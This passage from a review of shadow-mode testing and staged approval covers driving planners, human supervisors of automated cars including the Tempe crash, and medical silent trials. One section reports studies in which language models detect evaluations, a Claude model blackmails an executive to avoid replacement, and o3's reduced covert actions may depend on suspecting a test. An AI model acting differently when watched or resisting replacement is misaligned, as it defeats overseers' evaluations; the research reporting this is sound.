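Improving the recordings raised the correlation more than changing the formula did. The correlation rose to 0.54 when the researchers disturbed the expert's steering, so that the recordings included recoveries. It reached 0.77 when they added two cameras angled to the sides, which roughly capture the view from a car that has turned off its path. The best alternative formula reached 0.65 on the ordinary recordings. Cars in shadow mode could also carry side cameras, without disturbing the driver. The networks controlled only the steering, while the expert supplied the throttle and brakes, and Codevilla and colleagues were unsure whether the detailed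 results would hold on real roads.

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) found that open-loop and closed-loop scores could rank planners, the software that chooses a car's path, in opposite orders. The study tested planners in 1,118 scenarios of 15 seconds each in nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving. The open-loop score measured how closely a planned path matched the human driver's over the next eight seconds. The closed-loop score put the planner in control and measured collisions, progress, comfort and compliance with some traffic rules. Both scores run from 0 to 100, and the closed-loop figures below come from tests in which other vehicles reacted.

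| Planner | How it works | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | A small network that receives the lane's centre line and the car's own motion, but no information about other road users | 86 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | A learned planner | 83 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | A learned planner | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | A learned planner | 64 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed | Simulates 15 possible paths and picks the best | 42 | 92 |
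| IDM | A simple rule for following the vehicle ahead | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Hybrid | PDM-Closed with learned corrections to the later part of each path | 84 | 92 |

Without the hybrid, the rank correlation between the two columns is about −0.77. In one scenario, IDM drove safely but in a different lane from the human, so its open-loop score was low. PDM-Open predicted the human's lane correctly, but its small errors built up once it was in control and it left the road.

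The hybrid planner doubled PDM-Closed's open-loop score but drove no better in simulation. It corrects only the part of the path more than two seconds ahead, and the simulated car always received a new path before using that part. An authority that scores shadow decisions should therefore concentrate on the part of each plan that the vehicle would carry out before replanning.

The closed-loop scores also have weaknesses. All the planners received perfect information about their surroundings, and PDM-Closed chose its paths with a formula very similar to the closed-loop score. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) describes the same split in a public competition on nuPlan, where learned planners did relatively well in open loop and a mostly rule-based planner led in closed loop. Dauner and colleagues entered that leading planner, so the competition does not independently confirm their findings.

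### Scoring the path instead of the resemblance

Recordings of a human driver also include motion data that partly reveals what the driver will do next. Once the human starts to brake, a planner that receives the car's recent speed can predict more braking without using any information about the road. *NAVSIM* (2024) notes that "blind" planners, which only extrapolated the car's past motion, had matched the best results on a widely used set of recordings. If such a planner controlled the car, it would be extrapolating its own past mistakes. Shadow mode has the same problem, because the car's sensors measure motion produced by the human's driving.

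NAVSIM scores a planner by running a short simulation, not by measuring how closely its path matches the human driver's. The planner receives data from one moment of a real drive and outputs a fixed path for the next four seconds. The simulator moves the car along that path on a flat map while other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score is zero if the car causes a collision with another road user or leaves the road. Otherwise, it depends on progress, safety margins and comfort, so a safe path can score well even if it is in a different lane from the human's.

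The researchers also had to remove the easy moments, because on the unfiltered recordings a car that kept a constant speed and direction scored 79%, against 91% for the human drivers. Without the easy or badly labelled moments, the scores were 22% and 95%.

Across 151 planners in 396 scenarios, the new score tracked nuPlan's closed-loop score better than the older resemblance score did for every type of planner. The agreement was closer when the closed-loop test lasted 4 seconds than when it lasted 15, as expected if errors build up over time. The researchers warn that a high score still doesn't guarantee good closed-loop driving, because in the new score's test other road users can't react and the planner never has to deal with its own errors.

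More recently, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared NAVSIM scores with results from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test of 220 short routes in CARLA. They found eight driving systems with published results on both, and the rank correlation was 0.90. With so few systems, the true figure could plausibly be as low as 0.5. For seven systems scored by plain distance from the human's path, there was no significant correlation. (They report −0.36, although the figures in their table give about −0.14.)

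The 0.90 is limited evidence about safety because Bench2Drive's main score combines safety with progress, and progress was the part of the NAVSIM score that predicted it best, at 0.83. The figure for collision avoidance was only 0.45, partly because all eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on it, which left little variation to compare. SafeDrive had the best collision score of the eight but came fifth in closed loop, which Wang and colleagues attribute to penalties for driving too slowly. An authority concerned mainly with crashes would want a comparison between collisions predicted from logs and collisions that happen when the system is in control.

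A larger experiment found weaker correlations. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) tested 82 variants of one driving network on 36 CARLA routes averaging 1.5 kilometres. Two formulas with correlations of about 0.65 in Codevilla and colleagues' experiment had correlations of only 0.22 and 0.56 in this one. The routes were more complex, and the driving score also counted collisions and other infractions. NAVSIM's score had a weaker correlation than it had on nuPlan.

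Aich and colleagues raised the correlation to 0.69 by giving more weight to errors made when the network was uncertain. They measured uncertainty by running the network several times with random parts switched off and recording how much its answers varied. They also tried the method on small real vehicles. It predicted performance best in short staged scenarios, but on longer outdoor routes an unweighted error predicted the driving score better. They have not yet tested it on full-sized cars.

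### Comparing versions of the same system

Log scores may be more useful for comparing versions of one design. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Waymo researchers trained a series of models with the same simple architecture and increasing amounts of computing power. As computing power grew, both errors on recordings and failures in 30-second closed-loop simulations fell. The researchers suggest that earlier studies found a mismatch between the two measures partly because they compared models with different architectures and training objectives.

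This would be convenient for an authority that has to approve updates, but the evidence is limited. The Waymo researchers counted a run as a failure if the car collided or made much more or much less progress than the human driver, so the closed-loop test partly measured resemblance to that driver. Aich and colleagues' variants also belonged to one family, yet their correlations were modest.

Improving one component may not improve the whole system. *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch et al., 2025) combined several models that predict other road users' movements with several planners. Models that predicted more accurately on recordings didn't always lead to better driving. In some cases, the system drove at least as well with a model that had up to 86% fewer parameters than the full-sized version. Driving quality also depended on how consistent the predictions were from one moment to the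 next and how well they suited the planner. An authority that uses shadow decisions to approve a new perception module should therefore test it together with the planner that will use it.

### Pseudo-simulation

Pseudo-simulation is meant to recover some of the missing feedback from recordings by testing whether a planner can cope with the places its own decisions would have taken it. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues developed the five-step method for the second version of NAVSIM in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025).

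1. Before testing any planner, the researchers turn each recorded scene into a three-dimensional model. From this they generate camera images at places the car might have reached four seconds later. These places lie up to two metres to either side of the human's actual position, and as far forward or back as hard acceleration or braking could have put the car.
2. The planner sees the original recorded moment and commits to a four-second path. A simple simulator moves the car along it, with other vehicles reacting, and notes the score and the car's final position.
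3. The planner then makes a new four-second plan from each of the prepared places. Each place comes with a plausible recent motion, taken from a similar human drive.
4. The researchers average these second-stage scores, giving most weight to the places nearest to where the planner's own first path ended.
5. They multiply the first-stage score by this average.

In symbols, the final score is

*s* = *s*₁ × (Σ *wᵢsᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*), with *wᵢ* = exp(−*dᵢ*²/2*σ*²),

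where *s*₁ is the first-stage score, *sᵢ* is the score from place *i*, and *dᵢ* is the distance between that place and the end of the planner's first path. A small *σ* means that only the nearest places count for much. Suppose that a planner scores 0.9 on the original recording but drifts to one side. If the nearest prepared place has 80% of the weight and the planner scores 0.5 there, while it scores 1 at the others, the average is 0.6 and the final score is 0.54. A purely open-loop test would have reported 0.9.

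Cao and colleagues compared pseudo-simulation with eight-second closed-loop simulations in nuPlan, using 83 planners and 244 recorded moments. Pseudo-simulation scores had a correlation of 0.89 with closed-loop scores and accounted for about 80% of their variation, compared with 0.83 and about 70% for a single-stage test. The improvement is worthwhile, but the single-stage test already achieved most of the agreement. Pseudo-simulation needed an average of 13 plans per scene, whereas the full simulation needed 80.

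These 83 planners received perfect information about the objects around them, so the 0.89 doesn't show whether the generated camera images are good enough. The researchers tested the images separately, with a camera-based planner trained only on real data. It scored 62.3 on real images and 61.0 on generated images of the same moments, so using generated images made little difference. Its score fell to 44.2 at the displaced positions. Cao and colleagues attribute most of this drop to the planner struggling with departures from the human's path, although the later moments may also have been harder in themselves.

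Newer planners also do worse from displaced positions. In a March 2026 snapshot of the public leaderboard, the best learned planner, DrivoR, had a collision-avoidance score of 99.1 on the original recordings and 92.3 from the displaced positions. Testing it only on the original recordings would have made it look considerably safer.

Pseudo-simulation gives a planner only one chance to recover, so it can't reproduce a long negotiation with another driver. The simulated vehicles follow lane centres, and pedestrians don't react. The scoring ignores any violation that the human driver also committed in the same scene, which avoids penalising sensible manoeuvres but could excuse dangerous ones. Cao and colleagues don't claim that the scores predict performance on real roads.

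*Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) places pseudo-simulation between the original NAVSIM, which it classes as open-loop, and fully closed-loop tests such as Bench2Drive. A second survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), recommends at least one test based on real logs and one closed-loop test in which other road users react. In staged certification, pseudo-simulation could help an authority decide whether a system is ready for supervised operation, but it would not replace that stage.

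### Systems that can recognise a test

In the driving experiments, the two scores differ because the system encounters different situations when it is in control. A language model could introduce another error if it behaves differently when it can detect that its decisions will have no effect.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked the models which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and human judges scored 0.92. Both models and people found tests easier to spot in records of AI agents at work than in ordinary chats.

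In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where it could blackmail an executive to prevent its own replacement, and asked it to consider whether the situation was a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that the situation was a test. The researchers didn't control which conclusion the model reached, so other differences between the runs could explain part of the gap.

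*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence of cause and effect. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and the rate of these actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test, and further experiments showed that this awareness reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

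Developers have found similar behaviour in their own checks. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), which describes the model's safety testing, reports that in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit, the model said it suspected it was being tested. When researchers suppressed internal activity linked to such suspicions, the model misbehaved more in some tests.

These experiments used invented scenarios. Shadow mode uses real inputs, which would remove some of the clues that the agent is being tested, but it could also add new ones. For example, an agent that edits a file and later finds it unchanged has good reason to suspect that nobody is carrying out its decisions. If it behaves better when it suspects this, its shadow record will be too favourable, and collecting more records of the same kind won't correct the error.

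There is little reason to expect an ordinary driving network or tumour detector to make different decisions because it is being evaluated. A network that has learned to turn camera images into steering commands, but nothing about tests or approval, has no evident way to represent that it is under evaluation. Given the same inputs and the same frozen software, it should make the same decisions whether or not its output reaches the wheels. Engineers can check this by replaying identical inputs with the output connected and disconnected.

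Such a network can still perform differently in control for the reasons found in the driving experiments, so its inability to recognise a test removes only one source of error. The distinction between the two kinds of system may also become less clear. The second-placed team in the 2024 NAVSIM competition used a model that processes language and images, and an assessor would have less reason to assume that such a model can't recognise a test.

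### A monitor that stayed quiet for 26 days

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes a shadow phase for a monitor that watches a language-model agent in regular use. The agent writes digests and analyses, and sometimes turns an internal error into fluent but false text, as when it wrote up captured error pages as a "platform crisis". The monitor checks the agent's output once a day using five fixed rules based on past incidents. If a rule fires, a language model judges the case and must quote its evidence word for word.

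In shadow mode, the monitor's verdicts appeared in a separate part of a daily report and did not affect quality scores or alerts. Before reading the shadow data, Wu registered three conditions for putting the monitor into full operation. Every recurring false alarm had to be fixed. The monitor had to have made at least one confirmed catch or raised no alarms during the period. Running it on a day without alarms had to cost almost nothing.

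The monitor raised a false alarm on its first run, on 29 June 2026, the day before the registered period began. A rule meant to catch repetitive filler text flagged a star-rating field that about ten sources legitimately repeated. In full operation, the false alarm would have recurred every day. Wu corrected the rule that day, and the five rules raised no alarms from 30 June to 25 July. The monitor met all three conditions, so Wu put it into full operation.

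Shadow mode exposed that fault before it could disturb anyone. The 26 quiet days that followed also give some evidence about false alarms. If the days were independent, the formula for trials without a failure gives 95% confidence that the five rules would raise a false alarm on fewer than about 11% of similar days. That result applies only to the five rules. Another detector in the same monitor produced two false accusations in early July, which a person noticed by reading its reports critically.

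The quiet days provide almost no evidence that the monitor catches faults, because a monitor that could never raise an alarm would have produced the same record. To estimate a detection rate, an assessor needs to know how many faults there were to find. Wu's tests on stored examples are more informative. The five rules caught all six examples of known kinds of fault and none of the four examples of new kinds. Of the 24 past incidents that Wu examined, 16 had left no trace in the text that the monitor reads, so it could not have caught them with any rules.

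During full operation, the monitor also raised no alarms in the first 12 days that Wu analysed, so Wu declined to report what share of its alarms were correct. On 18 August, a person reading a routine report noticed two false labels describing how credible its sources were. None of the five rules could have detected them, and Wu added a sixth rule the same day.

The shadow phase also did not test whether the monitor's verdicts had their intended effects. While preparing to switch the monitor on, Wu found that the program never loaded the setting meant to activate it, so the monitor would have stayed in shadow mode without anyone noticing. Wu fixed this, but another fault appeared on the first day of full operation. According to the reports, the monitor's verdicts affected the quality scores, but the program added the verdicts too late to change the scores. A car or surgical robot could have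 a similar fault between its software and its brakes or instruments, and a log of shadow decisions would not reveal it.

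## Experiments on the people who supervise

Staged schemes rely on people to stop a system's bad actions during supervised operation and to judge its recorded decisions. Driving researchers have studied the first job closely because they can safely create failures on test tracks and in simulators.

### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, put 106 Volvo employees in a car that steered itself and followed another car around a test track. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved to reveal an obstacle about three seconds ahead, either a filled garbage bag or an inflatable car.

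In the first experiment, 30 drivers received brief instructions to supervise the car, which braked for an obstacle by itself. Eleven looked away or closed their eyes for more than eight seconds, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

In the other two experiments, the car did not brake. The 76 drivers received fuller instructions about what the car couldn't handle, and reminders if they looked away too much. The reminders kept their eyes on the road, but 21 of the 76 (28%) still hit the obstacle while looking at it. Classroom training made little difference. Of the 60 drivers who had it, 16 (27%) crashed, compared with 5 of the 16 (31%) who had only read instructions.

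*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) analyses the videos of the same 76 drivers. Those who crashed were generally slower to show surprise, grip the wheel, steer and brake, and some never touched the wheel. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel didn't produce earlier responses. All the drivers who crashed reported high trust in the car, and almost all said they had expected it to act. They gave these answers after the event, however, so some may have been explaining the crash to themselves.

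The 28% figure doesn't predict how professional test drivers would perform on public roads. A safety driver sat in the back, and some participants said that hitting the object probably wouldn't have been dangerous. Nobody drove the same scene manually, so the experiments can't show how many would have crashed without automation. They still undermine the assumption that a supervisor who sees a danger will act on it. Many of these drivers were waiting for the car to react, which is a different problem from the slow reactions DeKort objected to.

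### How quickly people take over

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies that measured how long drivers took to respond to a critical event or a request to take over. On average, drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment, and when a sound or vibration alerted them. They responded more slowly when they were holding a device or doing something else they had to look at. Average times in the literature ranged from 0.87 seconds, for braking at a bright red stop sign, to 19.8 seconds, when the car gave a 60-second countdown.

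An authority needs to know about the slowest supervisors, and an average can hide them. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with longer average takeover times also had a wider spread. A driver who never intervenes has no takeover time to measure, so the average can leave out the worst cases.

A system that detects that it has reached its limits can alert the supervisor. In a silent failure, the system stays on and gives no warning, so the supervisor has to notice the problem unaided. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) summarises several experiments on such failures. In one, drivers busy with other tasks responded more slowly and strayed further from their lane when lane-keeping failed. In another, drivers braked later than people who had been driving manually.

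Even an alert supervisor may have to struggle with the controls. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) had 24 people each take eight automated drives in a simulator. In every drive, the car headed silently for a motorcyclist unless the driver steered away. The more the driver's steering force conflicted with the car's, the less the driver felt that the car understood them, and drivers said that the car's resistance reduced their sense of control. George and colleagues consider the results preliminary. Because the car failed on every drive and the researchers had warned the drivers, the experiment provides little evidence about how vigilantly people supervise a reliable system.

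### Why reliability weakens supervision

Supervisors of a reliable system rarely find anything to correct, so they have less reason to keep checking and little practice at stepping in. The US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed the research on this problem in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), its report on a death in Tempe, Arizona, and found that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. Researchers usually call the problem automation complacency, and have found it in air traffic control and simulated industrial plants as well as in vehicles.

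Suppose that a system in a staged scheme makes 100 dangerous errors in a thousand hours and its supervisors miss 5% of them, so five get through. Engineers then cut the errors to ten, but the supervisors have grown used to a system that rarely fails and miss half. Five errors still get through, so supervised operation is no safer than before. If attention declines less steeply than this, supervised operation does become safer, but by less than the tenfold cut in errors.

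In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect over repeated use. Forty-five people each drove the same simulated city route five times, with a day or two between drives. For 22 of them, the automation worked perfectly until the last drive. For the other 23, every drive included five situations the automation couldn't handle, and it gave four seconds' warning before switching off. Near the end of the last drive, the car approached a construction barrier without slowing down or giving a warning. A driver travelling at 30 kilometres per hour had nearly six seconds to respond after passing a speed-limit sign.

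| Previous experience of the system | Drivers | Came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, or collided | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawless | 22 | 8 | 2 |
| Regular announced limits | 23 | 4 | 1 |

The drivers who had dealt with announced limits also reacted significantly faster. Three collisions are too few for a comparison between the groups. Nkusi and colleagues ran the two halves of the experiment months apart, and the second group already reported lower trust before its first drive, so experience of the limits may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result fits the finding that an earlier takeover speeds up the next one.

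One bad experience may not keep people alert for long. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) found that drivers' trust fell immediately after an automation failure but later recovered fully, and that drivers stopped their extra monitoring once the failure ended. Drivers in the simulated car could do other things until they were needed, so people with a strict duty to supervise might stay cautious for longer.

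### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in autonomous mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. According to the NTSB, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and discarded her earlier positions each time. It also could not predict that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk.

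The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to delay emergency braking by one second, to avoid braking hard for false alarms and to let the operator take over. After that second, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the crash. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during autonomous driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. When Volvo later simulated the crash with the car's own braking system on, the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

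The operator was the only remaining safeguard, and she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact, looked up with one second left, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. The investigators calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding in time.

The operator had completed three weeks of training and driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber had rewarded her for her performance. The investigators ruled out fatigue. About five months before the crash, the company had reduced its crews from two people to one, which gave the remaining operator more tasks and left no one else to keep watch. The investigators named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to counter complacency as contributing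 causes.

### What a takeover hides

Earlier on the same trip, the operator had passed through the same stretch of road without incident while looking down for 26.5 seconds straight. A log of takeovers and accidents would have recorded that pass as a success, just like a carefully supervised one. Uber's fleet had travelled the route about 50,000 times, but a count of uneventful trips couldn't show how many of them were supervised.

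Takeovers also distort the record, because nobody sees what the car would have done next. The invented figures below show how the two problems combine. In this example, a takeover always prevents an accident, supervisors never take over needlessly, and one in ten missed errors causes an accident.

| Per million miles | Dangerous errors | Takeovers | Accidents | Accidents if nobody supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
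| Original system, alert supervisors | 100 | 90 | 1 | 10 |
| Original system, inattentive supervisors | 100 | 50 | 5 | 10 |
| Improved system, inattentive supervisors | 20 | 10 | 1 | 2 |

If the supervisors' attention slips, takeovers fall from 90 to 50 even though the system hasn't improved. The accident rate rises fivefold, but a fleet that drives only 200,000 miles with inattentive supervisors still has about a 37% chance of having no accidents. The original system with alert supervisors has the same accident rate as the improved system with inattentive ones, but the original system would be five times as dangerous if nobody supervised either.

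An authority needs to estimate how many errors the supervisors miss so that it can separate the system's performance from theirs. Researchers estimate this by causing failures on purpose, and testers could do the same on a closed track with the people who will supervise the real system. Testers could also search the recordings for dangerous errors that nobody corrected, but that estimate would depend on how well the reviewers spot them.

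### Judging the recordings

Unlike drivers, reviewers can pause what they are watching, but their expectations can still mislead them. Drivers in Victor and colleagues' study looked straight at an obstacle and relied on the car to handle it. Automation bias could similarly lead a reviewer to accept a high-confidence label on an ambiguous image. This bias is most harmful when the reviewer's job is to find the machine's mistakes. If the machine is good, reviewers will see few mistakes, so they could also become complacent.

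Knowing the outcome causes a different error, hindsight bias, which makes an event seem more predictable than it was. This could easily have happened in the Tempe investigation. In a test at the site, a police officer driving at 5 miles per hour could see a colleague standing in for the pedestrian from 637 feet away. It would be unfair to expect the same of an operator travelling at 45 miles per hour who didn't know that anyone was there. The NTSB's investigators allowed for this, reasoning that even an attentive driver might have missed Herzberg when the sensors first detected her, because the car was still finishing a curve and drivers don't usually scan outside their lane there. They therefore also timed the driver's chance to respond from the end of the curve, 3.9 seconds before impact.

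Blinding can reduce both errors. Reviewers would first see only what was known when the decision was made, without the machine's answer or the outcome, and commit to a judgement about which actions were acceptable. They would then see the machine's choice and, finally, the later footage. This takes longer than asking someone to approve or reject a displayed answer, so an authority might reserve it for dangerous decisions and a random sample of the rest.

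When two people review the same records independently, their results can also be used to estimate how many bad decisions both missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 40 bad decisions, the other finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 24 of the first one's 40, or 60%. If that is also the second reviewer's success rate overall, there are about 50 bad decisions in total. Between them the reviewers found 46, so about four remain. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations.

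The estimate is too low if some mistakes are hard for everyone to see. If both reviewers see the machine's answer and defer to it in the same cases, its mistakes in those cases appear on neither list, and the reviewers' agreement looks reassuring. Double review is therefore much more informative when neither reviewer can see the machine's answer or the other reviewer's.

Recording operators helps only if someone reviews the recordings. Uber had cameras facing its operators, but its supervisors rarely watched the video, and usually did so only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 operators who had broken the rule on phones. The company kept records only of the checks that found a violation, so nobody could calculate how common phone use was. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of the operator in the Tempe crash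 before it happened.

### What might keep supervision effective

Cameras that track the driver's gaze only partly solve this problem. After the crash, Uber installed a system that sounds a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. It would probably have caught an operator watching television, but it wouldn't have helped the drivers on Volvo's test track who were already looking at the obstacle. Nkusi and colleagues' simulator also had a gaze alarm, which went off after five seconds of looking away or ten seconds in any thirty, but twelve of their 45 drivers still collided or came close. They suggest that such systems should also track how often a driver looks away for shorter periods, of about a second or more.

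Uber also went back to two people in each car. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two. If each person independently missed 20% of dangerous errors, both would miss only 4%. But two people who trust the same system, or are chatting, tend to miss the same things. In Uber's original crews, the second person recorded unusual events on a laptop, so it is uncertain whether that person would have seen Herzberg. The NTSB thought that a second operator could also remind the first one of their duties. A single crash can't show how large the benefit is, and a second operator limits how many cars a company can run, which is why Uber had cut its crews.

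Limits on shift length are sensible protection against fatigue, but there is weaker evidence that they prevent complacency. Uber's new limit was four hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a break after two, yet the Tempe crash happened after about 19 minutes in autonomous mode. In the experiment by Nkusi and colleagues, the failure also came after about 19 minutes, and in the one by Victor and colleagues, the obstacle appeared after 30.

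Giving supervisors regular practice is more promising. Drivers respond faster if they have taken over before, and those who had experienced limits the system announced were better at handling a later, unannounced failure. Ebinger and colleagues found that caution faded, so practice would have to be repeated, preferably in a simulator or on a closed track. Showing supervisors what the system will do next may also help. *From Awareness to Intent* cites an experiment in which projecting the car's planned path onto the windscreen improved drivers' responses to silent failures.

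Where a task allows enough time, the system can instead wait for a person's approval before each action. Emergency braking is too fast for this, but choosing a target or an aneurysm clip may not be. When approval is required, an inattentive operator who does nothing stops the action instead of letting it through. This arrangement also preserves better evidence, because the system records its proposal before the person responds. A rejected proposal remains in the log as a shadow decision, although its outcome stays unknown.

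Operators who supervise an autonomous system may start to approve its proposals out of habit. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, consider an imaginary AI that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. A controller who can't understand its recommendations in time may start to ignore them, or accept them without understanding them. Larwood et al. suggest monitoring operators for unusual patterns of acceptance, but don't test the idea. Acceptance rates would also be hard to interpret alone, because an operator who approves 99.9% of proposals might be careless or might be supervising an excellent system. Testers could check whether the operator is careless by adding some proposals they know to be bad, with a safeguard that prevents the system from carrying them out, and counting how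 many the operator approves.

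## Silent trials and supervised starts in medicine

Medical researchers have published dozens of shadow-mode studies, usually called silent trials. A hospital can run a diagnostic model alongside its doctors at little risk to patients, and a patient's later history often shows whether the model was right. Regulators have also let a few medical AI systems act on narrow tasks, with doctors checking their work at first.

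### How a silent trial works

The research team feeds the model data from new patients as they arrive, including the late and incomplete entries that a tidy historical dataset omits. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* specifies that the model's output goes to the researchers and stays out of the medical record.

The team later records what happened to each patient, such as the result of a biopsy or whether surgeons operated. The people who label these outcomes shouldn't see the model's predictions, because they might settle doubtful cases in its favour. The team then compares the model's accuracy on these patients with its accuracy on historical data. If the two are close, the model can move on to a trial in which doctors see its output. If accuracy has dropped, the team has to find the cause and repair the model, or abandon it. A repaired model needs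 testing on a new group of patients, because the team used the first group to find the fault.

Silent trials still need ethical review, though according to the orthopaedic guide, American ethics boards will probably expedite it. The boards must decide whether the software counts as a medical device and must require checks for bias between groups of patients. The guide also recommends that developers try the model on difficult inputs, such as images badly distorted by metal, before taking it any further.

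In *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, Tikhomirov and colleagues selected 75 studies from 891 articles published between 2015 and 2025. Most of the studies reported technical measures of accuracy. Far fewer described checking the model's outputs against what was clinically true in the hospital where it ran, and those checks varied widely in thoroughness. This omission is serious because an accuracy figure is only as reliable as the labels used to calculate it. Researchers also paid less attention to how staff and patients would deal with the tool.

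There were no formal guidelines for silent trials, a gap that Tikhomirov called "concerning" in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). McCradden leads a project that is writing guidelines and wants silent trials to be mandatory before hospitals adopt AI, according to the eye-care magazine mivision.

### A kidney model that flagged every scan

*The silent trial*, by Kwong and colleagues at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids), describes a model that failed its first silent trial. It was meant to use ultrasound images to predict which kidneys would need surgery in infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage of urine. The swelling often goes away by itself, but some infants have an obstruction that needs surgery. Doctors usually scan infants with hydronephrosis every three to six months for several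 years, and some also go through painful tests that involve radiation.

The team had 1,643 kidney scans from 294 patients and held back a random 20% for testing. On the test scans, the model had an AUROC of 0.90, which means it had a 90% chance of giving a higher score to a randomly chosen obstructed kidney than to a randomly chosen unobstructed one. Guessing would score 0.5. The model detected 92% of the obstructed kidneys and correctly classified 69% of the unobstructed ones.

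From August to December 2020, a separate research team recorded the model's predictions for new patients without showing the predictions to the treating doctors. On 523 scans from 150 patients, the AUROC fell to 0.50. The model had flagged every kidney as obstructed, including the 387 that weren't. Because it caught all 136 obstructed kidneys, a report that gave only the detection rate would have shown a perfect score.

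The team suspected several causes. The new patients were younger, averaging 35 weeks old compared with 61, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side. But giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51.

The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs, and the new ones were PNGs. Putting the new images through the same cropping and normalisation didn't help, but saving the results as JPEGs and loading them again raised the AUROC to 0.84 for the image-only version of the model. A test on held-back historical images couldn't have exposed this fault, because those images were JPEGs too. Such faults also depend on each hospital's equipment and software, which supports McCradden and colleagues' case for evaluating AI locally.

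The team had found the repair by experimenting on the silent-trial data, so they needed new patients to test it. They retrained the model on both sets of scans. In a second silent trial, with 711 scans from 202 patients, its AUROC was 0.92.

That AUROC overstates the recovery because it measures how well the model ranks kidneys and ignores where the threshold lies. The team had set the threshold to detect 90% of obstructed kidneys. In the second trial, the model detected 99% but cleared only 52% of the others, compared with 69% on the historical data. Surgeons did not operate on about four in five of the kidneys it flagged.

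The team also checked for bias, using a version of the model that included age and kidney side. It detected at least 95% of the obstructed kidneys in every group for which they could calculate a rate, but some groups were tiny. The rate for girls was 100%, based on six scans. By the formula for trials without a failure, six successes give 95% confidence only that the model misses fewer than about 39% of obstructed kidneys in girls. This also assumes that the six scans are independent, which may not hold, because the team counted repeated scans of the same child as separate cases.

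Surgery is also an imperfect label. Whether a child has an operation depends partly on the surgeon's judgement and the family's wishes, so the model learned to predict the decision to operate as well as the disease.

### What changes when doctors see the output

The SickKids trials measured accuracy on current patients, revealed a change in the patient population and exposed an unexpected fault in the data, all without affecting anyone's care. They couldn't show whether doctors would act on a correct warning, defer to a wrong one, or start ignoring the model after too many false alarms. The team also surveyed families, and 68% of the 44 who responded supported the use of AI in their care, but a questionnaire can't show how a family or a surgeon would respond to a prediction about a particular child.

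A silent trial also can't show whether patients do better. *AI as an intervention* recommends using silent trials to measure a proximal outcome (an early result linked to the one that matters) and prospective trials, especially randomised ones, to measure the benefit to patients. Even randomised trials often don't measure that benefit. Han, Acosta and colleagues, in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, reviewed 86 such trials and found that 81% had positive results, but most of these concerned diagnostic yield or performance.

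The obvious way to check the method is to compare a tool's silent results with its later results in live use, but published comparisons are hard to find. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, another review, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in routine practice.

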